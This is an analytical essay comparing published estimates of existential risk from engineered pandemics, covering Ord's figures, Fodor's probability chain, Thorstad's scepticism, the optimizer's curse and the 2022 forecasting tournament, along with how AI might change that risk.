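### A factor of three

Ord writes in the caption to his table that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower" and should represent the right order of magnitude. For engineered pandemics this gives a range from one in 90 to one in ten, or about 1 to 10 percent. The 2 percent from the Oxford survey of 2008 is within that range, but Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.01 percent for synthetic biology is about a hundred times lower than the bottom of it.

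Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, thought a factor of three was a surprisingly narrow margin of error. He wondered, half joking, whether the estimates might be 10 to 50 times too high or too low. He thought people might reasonably remain unsure of even the order of magnitude of an existential risk after a decade of work on it, though he allowed that some risks are better understood, such as asteroid impacts, for which astronomers have decent models. He also noted that a large estimate can be too high by a bigger factor than it can be too low. The risk from engineered pandemics could be a hundred times lower than one in thirty, but it can't be a hundred times higher, because a probability can't exceed one.

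A reader replied that the factor of three might come from rounding, which works for Ord's estimates of one in ten and one in 1,000 but not for one in thirty. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can put an estimate off by a factor of at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2. But one in thirty lies almost exactly halfway between one in ten and one in 100 on a logarithmic scale, so Ord must have used finer steps for it, and rounding to steps of that size would put him off by a factor of less than two.

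There is a better reason to side with Aird, and it comes from Ord's own account of how he forms these estimates. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a much better-informed person would be able to give a probability that he can't, so he spreads his belief over a broad range of possible answers and takes the average. Suppose he thought there was a one in four chance that small groups will eventually be able to build such weapons, in which case the risk is 12 percent, and a three in four chance that they won't, in which case it is 0.4 percent:

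0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 0.4% = 3.3%

These inputs are invented, but they give one in thirty. A person who held these beliefs would think there was a 75 percent chance that the better-informed answer was 0.4 percent, about an eighth of the published figure. Learning the truth would change their estimate by more than a factor of three either way. Ord made a similar point in the interview, saying that his large figures for uncertain risks could change the most with the least new evidence. That is hard to reconcile with a caption that seems confident about the order of magnitude.

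Aird told the same reader that the 2008 survey, the closest thing he knew of to Ord's table, gave a roughly similar estimate for engineered pandemics. People in this field had often seen one another's numbers, so the agreement may only reflect anchoring.

### What changed after 2020

In July 2021, more than a year into Covid-19, Ord told Clearer Thinking that his total for all risks was still one in six. He went back over the individual risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave to a conference of effective altruists on 4 February 2024. He said Covid was never an existential risk itself but showed how poorly prepared the world was. He had expected people to unite against a clear and present danger, and they did for a few months before dividing along the usual national and political lines. He was also disappointed by the World Health Organization and the main American public health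 agency, both of which he had held in very high regard.

He found the aftermath discouraging too. Biosecurity experts had expected governments to panic, spend heavily on preparation and then lose interest. Governments did not panic, and spending on defence against future pandemics was weak in Britain and weaker in the United States. Ord thinks a laboratory escape very plausibly caused the pandemic, with credible investigations about evenly split on the question, and he was surprised at how little anyone seemed to mind. Gain-of-function research continued much as before.

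Ord set his 2020 estimates below business as usual because he expected near misses to make people act. Covid was a very strong warning, and by his own account people did much less than he had hoped. The next warning might work better, particularly if it obviously involved an engineered pathogen. But although Ord doesn't draw this out, on this evidence his one in thirty should move some way back up towards the business-as-usual figure. The possible laboratory escape matters less to the total, because he never thought much of the risk came from research accidents.

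Other changes lowered the risk. New vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, and experts expected a Covid vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within a year. Every other measure against a pandemic only has to hold until a vaccine arrives, so faster development helps a great deal with any disease for which a vaccine is possible.

Ord was also excited about two technologies that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, from a patient or from waste water, and could reveal a new disease before anyone has symptoms. Better ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light could stop infections from spreading through the air in offices and schools. Neither requires much from the public, and research on them doesn't help attackers. But most of the benefit was still to come when he spoke, because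 someone had to pay for the equipment and install it.

He called the overall picture for pandemics mixed, with no clear direction, and gave no new number. He said that all his estimates were rounded and that none had moved very far. The new evidence may still have mattered, because an estimate that could easily be three times too high or too low doesn't need correcting after a fair amount of good and bad news.

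Ord does not appear to have published a revised figure in 2025 or 2026, and people still quote the old ones. A speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May gives his one in six as the odds of human extinction. This is a substantial error because more than half of the one in six comes from AI, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he wasn't claiming AI was an extinction risk, since a system that took control of the future might well keep humans around.

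### Language models and the growing pool

In the 2024 talk, Ord describes two ways AI affects pandemic risk. The first is by speeding up biology. When he was writing the book, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins. AlphaFold, an AI system, has since produced 200 million. He doesn't think this directly affects existential risk, but if new capabilities arrive faster, people have less time to foresee the dangers and prepare for them.

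The second is that language models could make it easier for malicious people to learn how to cause a catastrophic pandemic. Ord says this "isn't a qualitative change" in the risk, because biotechnology was already spreading quickly to people with less skill and simpler laboratories. Language models speed up this spread. He expects them to increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove these abilities from future systems, but he doesn't say by how much.

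AI's share of the risk can be large even if AI only speeds things up. If the annual risk doubles every ten years, bringing it forward by ten years doubles the risk in every year, so the total for the century roughly doubles and AI's share is about 50 percent. If instead there is hardly any risk until the necessary skills become common in 2060, and a constant risk from then until 2120, moving the start to 2050 adds ten dangerous years to sixty, and AI's share is only about 14 percent. Ord's remark is compatible with either figure, or with one well outside that range. It does suggest that AI has most effect on the risk from the small groups, which he had already judged to be the largest part of the total.

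It is also unclear how much the one in thirty already accounts for help from AI. Ord was forecasting a hundred years of biotechnology and gave even odds that people would build something more intelligent than humanity in that time, so he very likely expected biologists, or terrorists, to get some help from it. If his estimate includes that help, then treating one in thirty as the risk without AI and multiplying it by an estimate of uplift counts part of AI's contribution twice.

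## The sceptics' figures and arguments

Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty but published no calculation. In *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, Fodor (2020) listed five events that would all have to happen within a century for an engineered pandemic to cause human extinction, gave each a probability and multiplied them. The result was 0.0002 percent, or one in 500,000, so Ord's estimate is almost 17,000 times as high.

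### Fodor's five conditions

Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold:

| Condition | In words | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that could cause extinction is biologically possible | Very unlikely | 1% |
| People become able to make it within a century | Unlikely | 10% |
| Someone actually makes and releases it | Slightly less unlikely | 20% |
| Public health measures fail in every major country | Unlikely | 10% |
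| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | Unlikely | 10% |

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002

The first condition lowers the total most. Fodor assumes that about 7,000 survivors would be enough for humanity to continue, so a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of people, directly or indirectly. The deadliest infection he knows of that spreads easily between people kills about 90 percent of those who catch it. The Black Death killed up to half the population of Europe, and invasion and plague killed up to 90 percent in parts of sixteenth-century Mesoamerica, yet civilisation continued in both places. He doubts that famine or war would kill the remaining survivors, because they would have more stored food per person and be less able to fight.

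On the second condition, he argues that changing one property of a pathogen tends to change others, and that biologists are far from understanding these trade-offs well enough to choose every property freely. On the third, he thinks that few groups want to kill everyone and that any that did would struggle to test such a weapon unnoticed. He also disputes Ord's worry that a state might build one as a deterrent. A state can test a nuclear bomb openly and its enemies still have no practical defence, but it could hardly prove that it had a new pathogen without revealing enough for other countries to prepare for it.

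His last two conditions are about the response. He thinks one country with a successful public health response would probably be enough to prevent extinction. He also points out that when more people can use biotechnology, more can use it to detect and cure disease, and that far more research goes into curing diseases than causing them. This is a fair correction to Ord's argument about the growing pool of people who can use biotechnology, but it doesn't show that defenders will win, because an attacker can choose when to start and a vaccine takes months even when everything goes well.

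Fodor says that nobody should take his exact numbers very seriously. He defends the method because readers can see which step they disagree with, whereas Ord gave them nothing to check. But the result depends heavily on how he turned words into numbers. He could reasonably have used 5 percent for "very unlikely", 20 percent for "unlikely" and 30 percent for the third condition. With the same arguments, the answer would then be about one in 8,300, which is 60 times his estimate.

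### How the chain holds up

A reader with a background in biosecurity agreed with Fodor that causing extinction with a pandemic would be extremely hard today, but thought he was oddly confident that no suitable pathogen could exist. Both this reader and Aird pointed out that something that wouldn't evolve naturally could still be physically possible. The reader also expected the relevant science to improve drastically within a hundred years, and thought the essay's weakest claim was that hardly anyone would want such a weapon, since the Soviet Union and other states had put enormous effort into weapons intended to spread widely and kill civilians.

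The reader gave no alternative probabilities. Raising the conditions to 50 percent one after another shows how much each objection could matter:

| Conditions raised to 50% | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 |
| The pathogen is possible | 1 in 10,000 |
| People can also make it | 1 in 2,000 |
| Someone also releases it | 1 in 800 |
| All five | 1 in 32 |

Even someone who accepted all three objections at these values would estimate a risk only about 27 times lower than Ord's. The rest of the gap comes from the response to the pandemic, which the reader barely discussed. As the last row shows, anyone who accepts Ord's one in thirty chance of extinction must think each of the five steps has roughly an even chance, including the failure of public health measures in every major country.

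Fodor's chain also covers only extinction, while Ord's figure includes permanent collapse. Aird pointed this out but didn't think it explained much of the disagreement, because Ord is fairly optimistic about recovery and the chain already includes cases where the remaining population is too small to survive. If permanent collapse were nine times as likely as extinction, Fodor's total would rise tenfold and still be about 1,700 times lower than Ord's. But Aird may have given the difference too little weight. Collapse doesn't require a pathogen that kills 99.9999 percent of people, so the 1 percent probability Fodor assigns to the first condition no longer applies. The dispute then depends on whether the survivors would recover.

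Multiplying a long chain of guesses can also make an estimate too low, because each new condition can only reduce the probability and people often forget that the conditions are related. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who is sceptical of these estimates, gives the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2 percent, by assuming he had a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the connection between the stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he looked.

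*What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on AI risk, describes a similar problem. Someone who knows nothing about four layers of protection against an AI disaster might give each a 50 percent chance of failing, which makes the chance that all four fail 6.25 percent. But if two of the layers work partly by the same means, the failure of one is evidence that the other will fail too, so 50 percent is then too low for the other.

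Fodor's conditions overlap in the same way. He doubts that a suitable pathogen could exist partly because quarantine might contain it, and quarantine comes up again in his fourth condition. If the first three conditions hold, someone has already made and released a pathogen capable of killing everyone. A 10 percent chance that public health measures then fail everywhere looks low, and if they do fail, medicine should be more likely than usual to fail too. Raising those two probabilities to 50 percent each multiplies the total by 25.

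A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Fodor used this method for AI as well, multiplying the probabilities of four conditions to get a 0.05 percent chance of catastrophe from AI that doesn't share human values. One reader put different probabilities on the same conditions and got about 1 percent. Without changing their views, the reader then redrew the chain so that many AI systems could take power together, rather than the single system in Fodor's version, and got 8 percent. Fodor's pandemic chain likewise follows a single pathogen, so it leaves out attacks that use several.

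Multiplication is still a reasonable method despite these objections. titotal defends it because an event with many necessary steps really is less likely than one with few, and a forecaster who ignored the stages of a nomination contest would have overrated many candidates who faded early. The objections give good reasons to think that one in 500,000 is too low, perhaps by a factor of hundreds, but reaching one in thirty would require much more pessimism about the response than any of the replies defend. Some arguments for that pessimism may have been withheld deliberately, since the biosecurity reader warned that people in the field, like Ord, often keep their reasons to themselves.

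Fodor's pandemic chain doesn't include AI, though AI could affect several of the conditions. If AI doubled both the chance that people could make the pathogen and the chance that someone did, it would quadruple the total probability, and AI's share of the risk would be 75 percent. If AI also halved the chance that medicine came too late, the total would only double, and AI's share would be 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why measuring how much AI helps attackers isn't enough to determine its share.

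### Thorstad's case for starting from doubt

Thorstad argues that because most events have almost no chance of ending humanity, anyone who proposes a probability of one in thirty should give a detailed argument for it. He offers no estimate of his own to set against Ord's. He complains that effective altruists stress how large the numbers about the future can be but not how small its probabilities can be, which may be one in 10 billion or much lower. He found it hard to get people to tell him what the threat was supposed to be, so he began by collecting about a dozen reasons for doubt in Parts 9 to 11 of his series.

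One reason for scepticism is that the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat that lived on Christmas Island. Thorstad reports that the outbreak response in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have reduced Covid cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. He also quotes a leading expert on the Soviet weapons programme, who concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. He cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who studied the risks of synthetic biology and expect any bioterrorist to use a mediocre pathogen and crude methods, with far fewer deaths than people imagine.

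Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds some newer support for the sceptics, drawn from her interviews for the Golden Gate Institute for AI with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. She found that bioweapons are difficult to make and that near-term developments in AI may change this less than people expect. If so, a bioweapon that could end humanity must be even harder to make.

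Thorstad then searches Ord's chapter for an argument that would overcome these doubts. He finds mostly facts that sceptics also accept: laboratories have accidents, biotechnology is getting cheaper, and the treaty against biological weapons is weak. None of these facts shows that anyone will be able to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord's evidence about Aum Shinrikyo concerns motive, but Thorstad thinks evidence of means is missing. On means, Ord asks what will happen once members of such a group can create a global pandemic, and Thorstad replies that a question isn't an argument. Thorstad also thinks the idea of a doomsday pathogen as a deterrent is too important to rest on one sentence, especially when states already have nuclear weapons.

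He is less convincing on natural pandemics. He doubts Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 because, he says, nobody believes that 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would include an existential catastrophe. One reader answered that the right comparison is with 10,000 natural pandemics of all kinds, some much deadlier than Covid-19.

Readers also challenged his claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure. One counted the evidence in Part 10 and found a group of researchers at King's College London, a panel one of them had convened, and one other set of authors. Another noted that a prominent sceptical expert was talking about the near term, and that people who worry about the next hundred years can agree with her about the next ten. The biorisk experts' median of 1 percent in the 2022 tournament doesn't look like deep scepticism either, though the group was tiny.

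The best answer to Thorstad is compatible with nearly all of his evidence. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that small groups won't be able to build weapons like this at any point this century, and treats the risk in that case as zero. If small groups do become able to build them, the chance of an existential catastrophe is one in ten. The overall risk is then 1 percent. To lower it to one in 500,000 without changing the one in ten, this person would have to be 99.998 percent sure that small groups won't be able to build the weapons. The failures of Soviet scientists and the limits of today's amateurs can't justify that much confidence about biotechnology in 2100.

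But this kind of reasoning is easy to abuse. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes estimating the chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption within 50 years. The man thinks it would be overconfident to be 99 percent sure that it won't, so he answers 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high. The 10 percent in the answer to Thorstad could be the same kind of mistake. Ord's evidence about falling costs gives it some support, but no one has shown publicly that cheaper techniques will eventually allow an existential catastrophe. Thorstad is right that Ord hasn't established one in thirty, but Thorstad's own evidence doesn't establish that the risk is tiny, and in one place he describes estimates of 1 to 3.3 percent as only "a bit too high".

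Past attacks don't provide a neutral baseline for estimating the risk. titotal took a published set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, extended the trend in their death tolls to the world's whole population, and got a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism model implies a risk more than 20,000 times as high over the same period, because the frequency of chemical and biological attacks falls much more slowly as death tolls rise. titotal's figure is as fragile as theirs, since a slight downward curve in the trend would reduce it a thousandfold. titotal recommends not taking the estimate seriously.

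Intuitive estimates are no steadier, because they can change with how the question is asked. titotal describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which members of the public gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5 percent. When the researchers showed people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was one in 15 million. Anyone who publishes an extinction probability has to choose between these formats, and that choice could affect the figure more than the evidence does.

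### The optimizer's curse

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, gives a reason for distrusting high estimates that has nothing to do with biology. When people estimate many things imperfectly and pick out the highest estimate, they tend to pick one that is too high. This is the optimizer's curse. Suppose threat A has a 0.25 percent chance of ending humanity and threat B a 1 percent chance. If a researcher puts A at 2 percent and B at 1.1 percent, A comes out on top because of the error, and its estimate is eight times too high. Had the researcher underestimated A by the same factor, nobody would be talking about it.

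The model simulates a researcher who does this for 100 threats:

1. It draws a true probability for each threat from a power law with an exponent of 2, starting at one in 10 million. Under this rule, threats that are ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare.
2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error. The errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.
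3. It ranks the estimates and compares the highest with the true probability of the same threat.

Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat's probability was more than 50,000-fold. The researcher typically gave it about a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, when the true chance was around one in a million.

The factor is so large because of the model's assumptions. Each threat has a one in 100,000 chance of truly being above 1 percent, so a list of 100 threats has a one in 1,000 chance of containing one. About 2 percent of estimates are too high by a factor of 10,000 or more, so a list of 100 usually contains a couple of these errors. A threat that appears to be at 1 percent in this model is therefore nearly always a tiny one that has been greatly overestimated.

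titotal varied the inputs and got very different answers:

| Inputs | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| Original model | More than 50,000 times |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | About 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats instead of 100 | About 1 million times |
| Exponent 1.5, errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude | More than 100 times |

The last row was a response to a reader, dan.pandori, who objected that the true threats spanned only about two orders of magnitude while the errors spanned eight, so the errors were bound to dominate. titotal replied that the curse was still severe with milder inputs, and that experts' answers to some extinction questions differ by 11 orders of magnitude. That disagreement is good evidence of large individual errors, since the experts can't all be nearly right, but it is weaker evidence of a large error in a group's average, where some of the errors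 may cancel.

Another reader, Jack_S, made the more serious objection that the model leaves out dangerous threats by assumption and gives the researcher no way to learn from evidence. The power law is the weak point, as titotal more or less concedes. Power laws often describe the sizes of one kind of disaster, such as earthquakes, but nobody knows whether they also describe the chances that different threats, such as asteroids and pandemics, will end humanity. The simulated lists look a lot like Ord's table, but this isn't evidence for the model, because titotal set the scale so that the top estimates would come out at a few percent.

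### Whether it applies to engineered pandemics

The factor of 50,000 is for the top-ranked threat, and Ord ranked engineered pandemics second, below AI. But the second-highest of 100 noisy estimates also ranks there mostly by luck, and under the same assumptions it would typically be more than 10,000 times too high. The length of Ord's table, only about ten rows, doesn't matter much either, because titotal counts every threat that someone considered briefly and dismissed.

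How uncertain the estimate is compared with the others on the list matters more. In another version of the model, the well-understood half of the threats had errors of one order of magnitude and the speculative half had errors of two. The top speculative threat appeared 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, when it was really about a quarter as dangerous. Engineered pandemics fall between the two groups, since there is more evidence about them than about AI takeover but very little about whether they could cause extinction. The curse could therefore have inflated Ord's figure for pandemics less than his figure for AI and more than the one for nuclear war.

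Jack_S also argued that people had noticed the danger from AI before anybody ranked it, and that many had come to believe in it independently because the arguments were good. Governments similarly recognised the danger of biological weapons and banned them decades before any Oxford survey, but they banned them as weapons of war, which is no evidence for a particular probability of extinction. titotal thinks that one group's early overestimate can spread through a close community, which is plausible here because the published estimates are linked.

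The curse also applies only to estimates that nobody has corrected for it. A company bidding in an auction knows that the winner is often the bidder who overvalued the prize, so it bids less than its own valuation. A forecaster can make a similar correction by starting from how dangerous threats usually are and adjusting only as far as the evidence justifies. If the starting point is right, the forecaster's highest estimate needs no further reduction. Another reader, Jim Buhler, pointed out that a starting point is easy to find for health charities because they have many past results, and asked whether anyone has one for existential risks.

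Ord describes his figures as averages over many possible answers, so they may include some correction for thin evidence. titotal doubts that people who lower their estimates out of modesty do so by the right amount, and found no existential risk estimate with an explicit correction of this kind. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, divided its estimate for deworming by about eight because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial, and extinction estimates have no trials to rely on.

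The size of any correction to Ord's figure depends on the inputs chosen. Dividing one in thirty by 50,000 gives one in 1.5 million, which is lower than Fodor's estimate. Dividing it by 100, as in the milder run, gives one in 3,000. titotal doesn't apply the model to pandemics in this way and warns against putting a precise number on the overestimate. The large correction will seem natural to someone who already thinks such dangers are extremely rare, while someone who thinks biotechnology will soon make them common will see a need for almost no correction. Thorstad and Ord disagree about starting points in the same way, and the simulation can't settle this, because its result depends on the starting point titotal chose.

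## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the range 80,000 Hours adopted

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put people who disagreed into the same teams and offered them money to change one another's minds. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 14 on biological risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which treats the results as the "gold standard" for biological catastrophe, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group of superforecasters or experts, and later joined mixed teams and forecast again. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, the organisers rewarded people on the distant questions for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

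### A question without reasons

The organisers kept the question about extinction from engineered pathogens out of the tournament. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, attributes the decision to funders' concerns that written arguments about how a pathogen could kill everyone might help somebody who wanted to try (an information hazard). Participants instead answered the question in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. The published medians come from the second survey, which 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed.

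Readers can see the two groups' medians but can't find out what led to them, as with the estimates in Ord's book.

The teams' comments on extinction from AI are the nearest substitute, since an AI system would face some of the same obstacles as a pathogen. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps 10,000 in uncontacted tribes, and either group alone would exceed the tournament's cut-off of 5,000 survivors. Another thought that a single fully isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. Arguments like these could explain why the superforecasters thought a catastrophe so unlikely to end in extinction, but not why the biorisk experts disagreed.

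The teams did discuss a milder outcome, an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median probability of this by 2100 was 4 percent, and the biorisk experts' was 10.25 percent. According to Williams, most teams expected technology to let more people make dangerous pathogens, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make one that was both deadly and contagious enough. Many also doubted that anyone would want to use it, since a state can't aim a contagious disease at its enemies and has other weapons it can aim. Others replied that this matters less to a country without nuclear weapons that wants a deterrent, or to a group that wants to kill everyone.

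The biorisk experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by others. The superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, expected more of these attacks, with medians of 0.15 by states and 0.038 by others. Yet the experts gave a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic killing at least 80 million people by 2100. They may have expected nearly all of the danger to come after 2050, or from accidents. Williams also suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to a disaster.

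### Biology beside AI and nuclear war

These are the medians for extinction by 2100. The specialists in each row are experts on that risk, so the last column combines the views of different people:

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

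The superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 38 times as high for AI as for engineered pathogens, while the specialists' was three times as high. The AI medians come from the main tournament. They were lower among people who also completed the survey afterwards, at 0.225 percent for superforecasters and 2 percent for AI experts. Some of the AI risk may be biological, since several teams listed pathogens among the ways an AI system could kill people.

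Williams reports that every group in the tournament, including experts from other fields, ranked biology below both AI and nuclear war as a cause of extinction. This is clearly true of the superforecasters, but the biorisk experts' 1 percent is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55 percent, so the ranking doesn't hold if each field's specialists judge their own risk. The difference may have more to do with the specialists than the risks, since people who choose to work on pandemics probably think they are unusually dangerous.

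The superforecasters also disagreed with Ord about which risks are greatest. He considers an engineered pandemic 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas they considered nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Dividing all of Ord's estimates by the same number to correct for overconfidence therefore wouldn't reproduce theirs. Ord's inclusion of permanent collapse as well as extinction could explain part of the difference, but only if he thinks collapse is far more likely after a pandemic than after a nuclear war.

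### How much weight the medians can bear

The biorisk experts' median of 1 percent is one person's answer, the fourth highest of seven. Half of the 14 experts who began the tournament didn't complete the final survey. The original group included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors and one professor. Six worked on health security and only one on synthetic biology.

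The group was also probably worried before the tournament began. The organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk and through an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. About 42 percent of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Williams told a reader that the biorisk experts were probably more concerned about catastrophe than people at an ordinary global health security conference would be. The 1 percent figure is therefore a reasonable summary of opinion among people who already study these disasters, but a poor summary of opinion in biology or public health.

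It isn't clear that expertise produced the higher estimates either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biology and nuclear war. Knowledge of viruses wouldn't explain a high estimate for nuclear war, so a general outlook on how fragile civilisation is probably explains much of the pattern. One reader suggested that personality might matter, because experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are likely to be unusually open to strange ideas.

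The superforecasters' figure has a different weakness. Between the first survey and the second, their median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell by about a factor of ten, from around one in 1,000, while the biorisk experts' rose slightly. Dropouts don't explain this, because Williams found the same changes among people who answered both times. Nothing about pathogens changed that much between June and October, but months of discussion about how hard it would be for AI or a nuclear war to reach the last survivors may have made extinction from any cause seem less likely.

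Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. Forecasts about 2100 make that easy because forecasters won't be held to account for their errors. Participants also gave more ordinary explanations. One recalled hastily written notes, waits of more than a week for a reply, and a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. The failure to agree is therefore weaker evidence of a deep disagreement than it would be if the two sides had talked at length.

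Neither group has a long-range track record that could show whose forecasts are more reliable. Even on the 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the superforecasters and the experts about equally accurate overall.

More questions will resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to use them to learn whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. One of these questions concerns disease, but it won't show which group to trust because both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

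The organisers' scoring points towards lower estimates, because participants who were better at predicting one another's answers gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. For AI, the top-scoring fifth of specialists gave a median of 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all specialists. But predicting other participants' answers is a different skill from predicting what will happen in 2100, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

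### From the tournament to 80,000 Hours

In March 2020, 80,000 Hours replaced a 2016 profile with *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, by Gregory Lewis, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Lewis knew of only one survey of experts, from 2008. He reported its 2 percent estimate for extinction from an engineered pandemic but told readers to give it little weight. He also included Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models, whose estimates he thought might be too low. He gave no range of his own. A shorter 80,000 Hours profile by Arden Koehler and Benjamin Hilton, first published in April 2020, called the chances of a catastrophe that threatened humanity's future "uncomfortably high".

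The 2026 version of the shorter profile also calls the odds uncomfortably high, but it relies on different numbers. 80,000 Hours now describes the tournament's figures as "perhaps the best estimates" and has moved the older ones to a footnote. The figures in Lewis's profile ranged roughly from one in 625,000 to one in 50 per century, while the new profile puts the chance of human extinction between one in 50,000 and one in 100. The range is narrower because 80,000 Hours changed its source, not because anyone had learned how likely a pathogen is to kill everyone.

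The summary at the top of the same page has a different range. It says that some researchers put the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe within the next 100 years at greater than one in 10,000, and potentially as high as one in 100. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain why the bottom of the range has moved by a factor of five, but the tournament's medians suggest an answer:

| End of the range | Matching median |
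|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | Superforecasters, natural pathogens (0.0018%, or 1 in 56,000) |
| 1 in 10,000 | Superforecasters, engineered pathogens (0.01%) |
| 1 in 100 | Biorisk experts, engineered pathogens (1%) |

If this is right, the wider range has the natural risk at one end and the engineered risk at the other. It starts too low to be a range for all biological extinction risk, because the total can't be smaller than the engineered part. Adding the superforecasters' two medians gives a total of about one in 8,500. The summary's range is better to quote for engineered pandemics.

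The summary has its own problems, though. Its "greater than" presents one in 10,000 as a minimum, but that figure is a median, so about half of the superforecasters gave it or a lower one. The superforecasters also aren't researchers in the field. The tournament's forecasts stop at 2100, while the summary refers to the next 100 years, which matters if the risk is growing.

Both ranges span only the medians of two groups, so they leave out most of the disagreement. Even on the milder question about the deaths of 1 percent of humanity, individual forecasts within each group ranged from about 1 to 25 percent. 80,000 Hours says that some participants' answers were many orders of magnitude higher than others'. It also warns that there is little evidence anyone can forecast accurately over decades, and that the experts already worked on catastrophic risks. These warnings appear in the body of the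 profile, but the summary mentions only that the risk is difficult to assess.

The footnote of older estimates gives Pamlin and Armstrong's figure as 0.0001 to 5 percent, but both numbers come from their row for pandemics in general. The footnote omits their estimate for synthetic biology.

80,000 Hours thinks an existential catastrophe is more likely to come from AI than from biology, in line with the tournament's forecasts. It considers pandemics somewhat less pressing than AI but "probably not massively less", a judgement that also reflects how much good an extra person could do in each field. It describes several ways AI might add to the biological risk, but it doesn't say how much of the one in 10,000 or the one in 100 is due to AI.

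The tournament's forecasts don't show how much of the risk comes from AI. Each participant gave a single probability that already included any help they expected AI to give attackers or defenders. Calculating AI's share would require a second forecast from the same people, for a world in which AI gave no help. Participants also stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, when probably few of them had much experience asking a chatbot about biology. A later survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, collected estimates with and without certain AI abilities, but for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which is far short of extinction.

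## Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 1 to 3 percent

In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025, Snyder-Beattie gave his own estimate of 1 to 3 percent for the chance of a biological catastrophe that "would actually threaten human survival". This was much higher than the estimates in his paper with Millett eight years earlier. By then he ran the biosecurity programme at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and had given out hundreds of millions of dollars to reduce biological risks.

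### The question he was answering

The host, Rob Wiblin, had asked about the chance, "within our lifetimes", of a milder catastrophe, one bad enough that everyone leaving the house should wear a good respirator. Snyder-Beattie replied with an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of about a 50 percent chance of a pandemic at least as bad as Covid-19 in the next 25 years. He then raised the question of human survival himself and answered 1 to 3 percent without giving a period, so the time frame comes from Wiblin's question.

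The outcome that the 1 to 3 percent refers to also changes during the conversation. At first it is a catastrophe that threatens human survival, which could still leave survivors. Moments later, Snyder-Beattie said he was more likely to die in a biological catastrophe than in a car accident, and he agreed when Wiblin restated this as everyone dying. Wiblin's written summary of the episode gives the figure as the risk of human extinction. If half of the catastrophes that threatened survival caused extinction, the chance of extinction would be only 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

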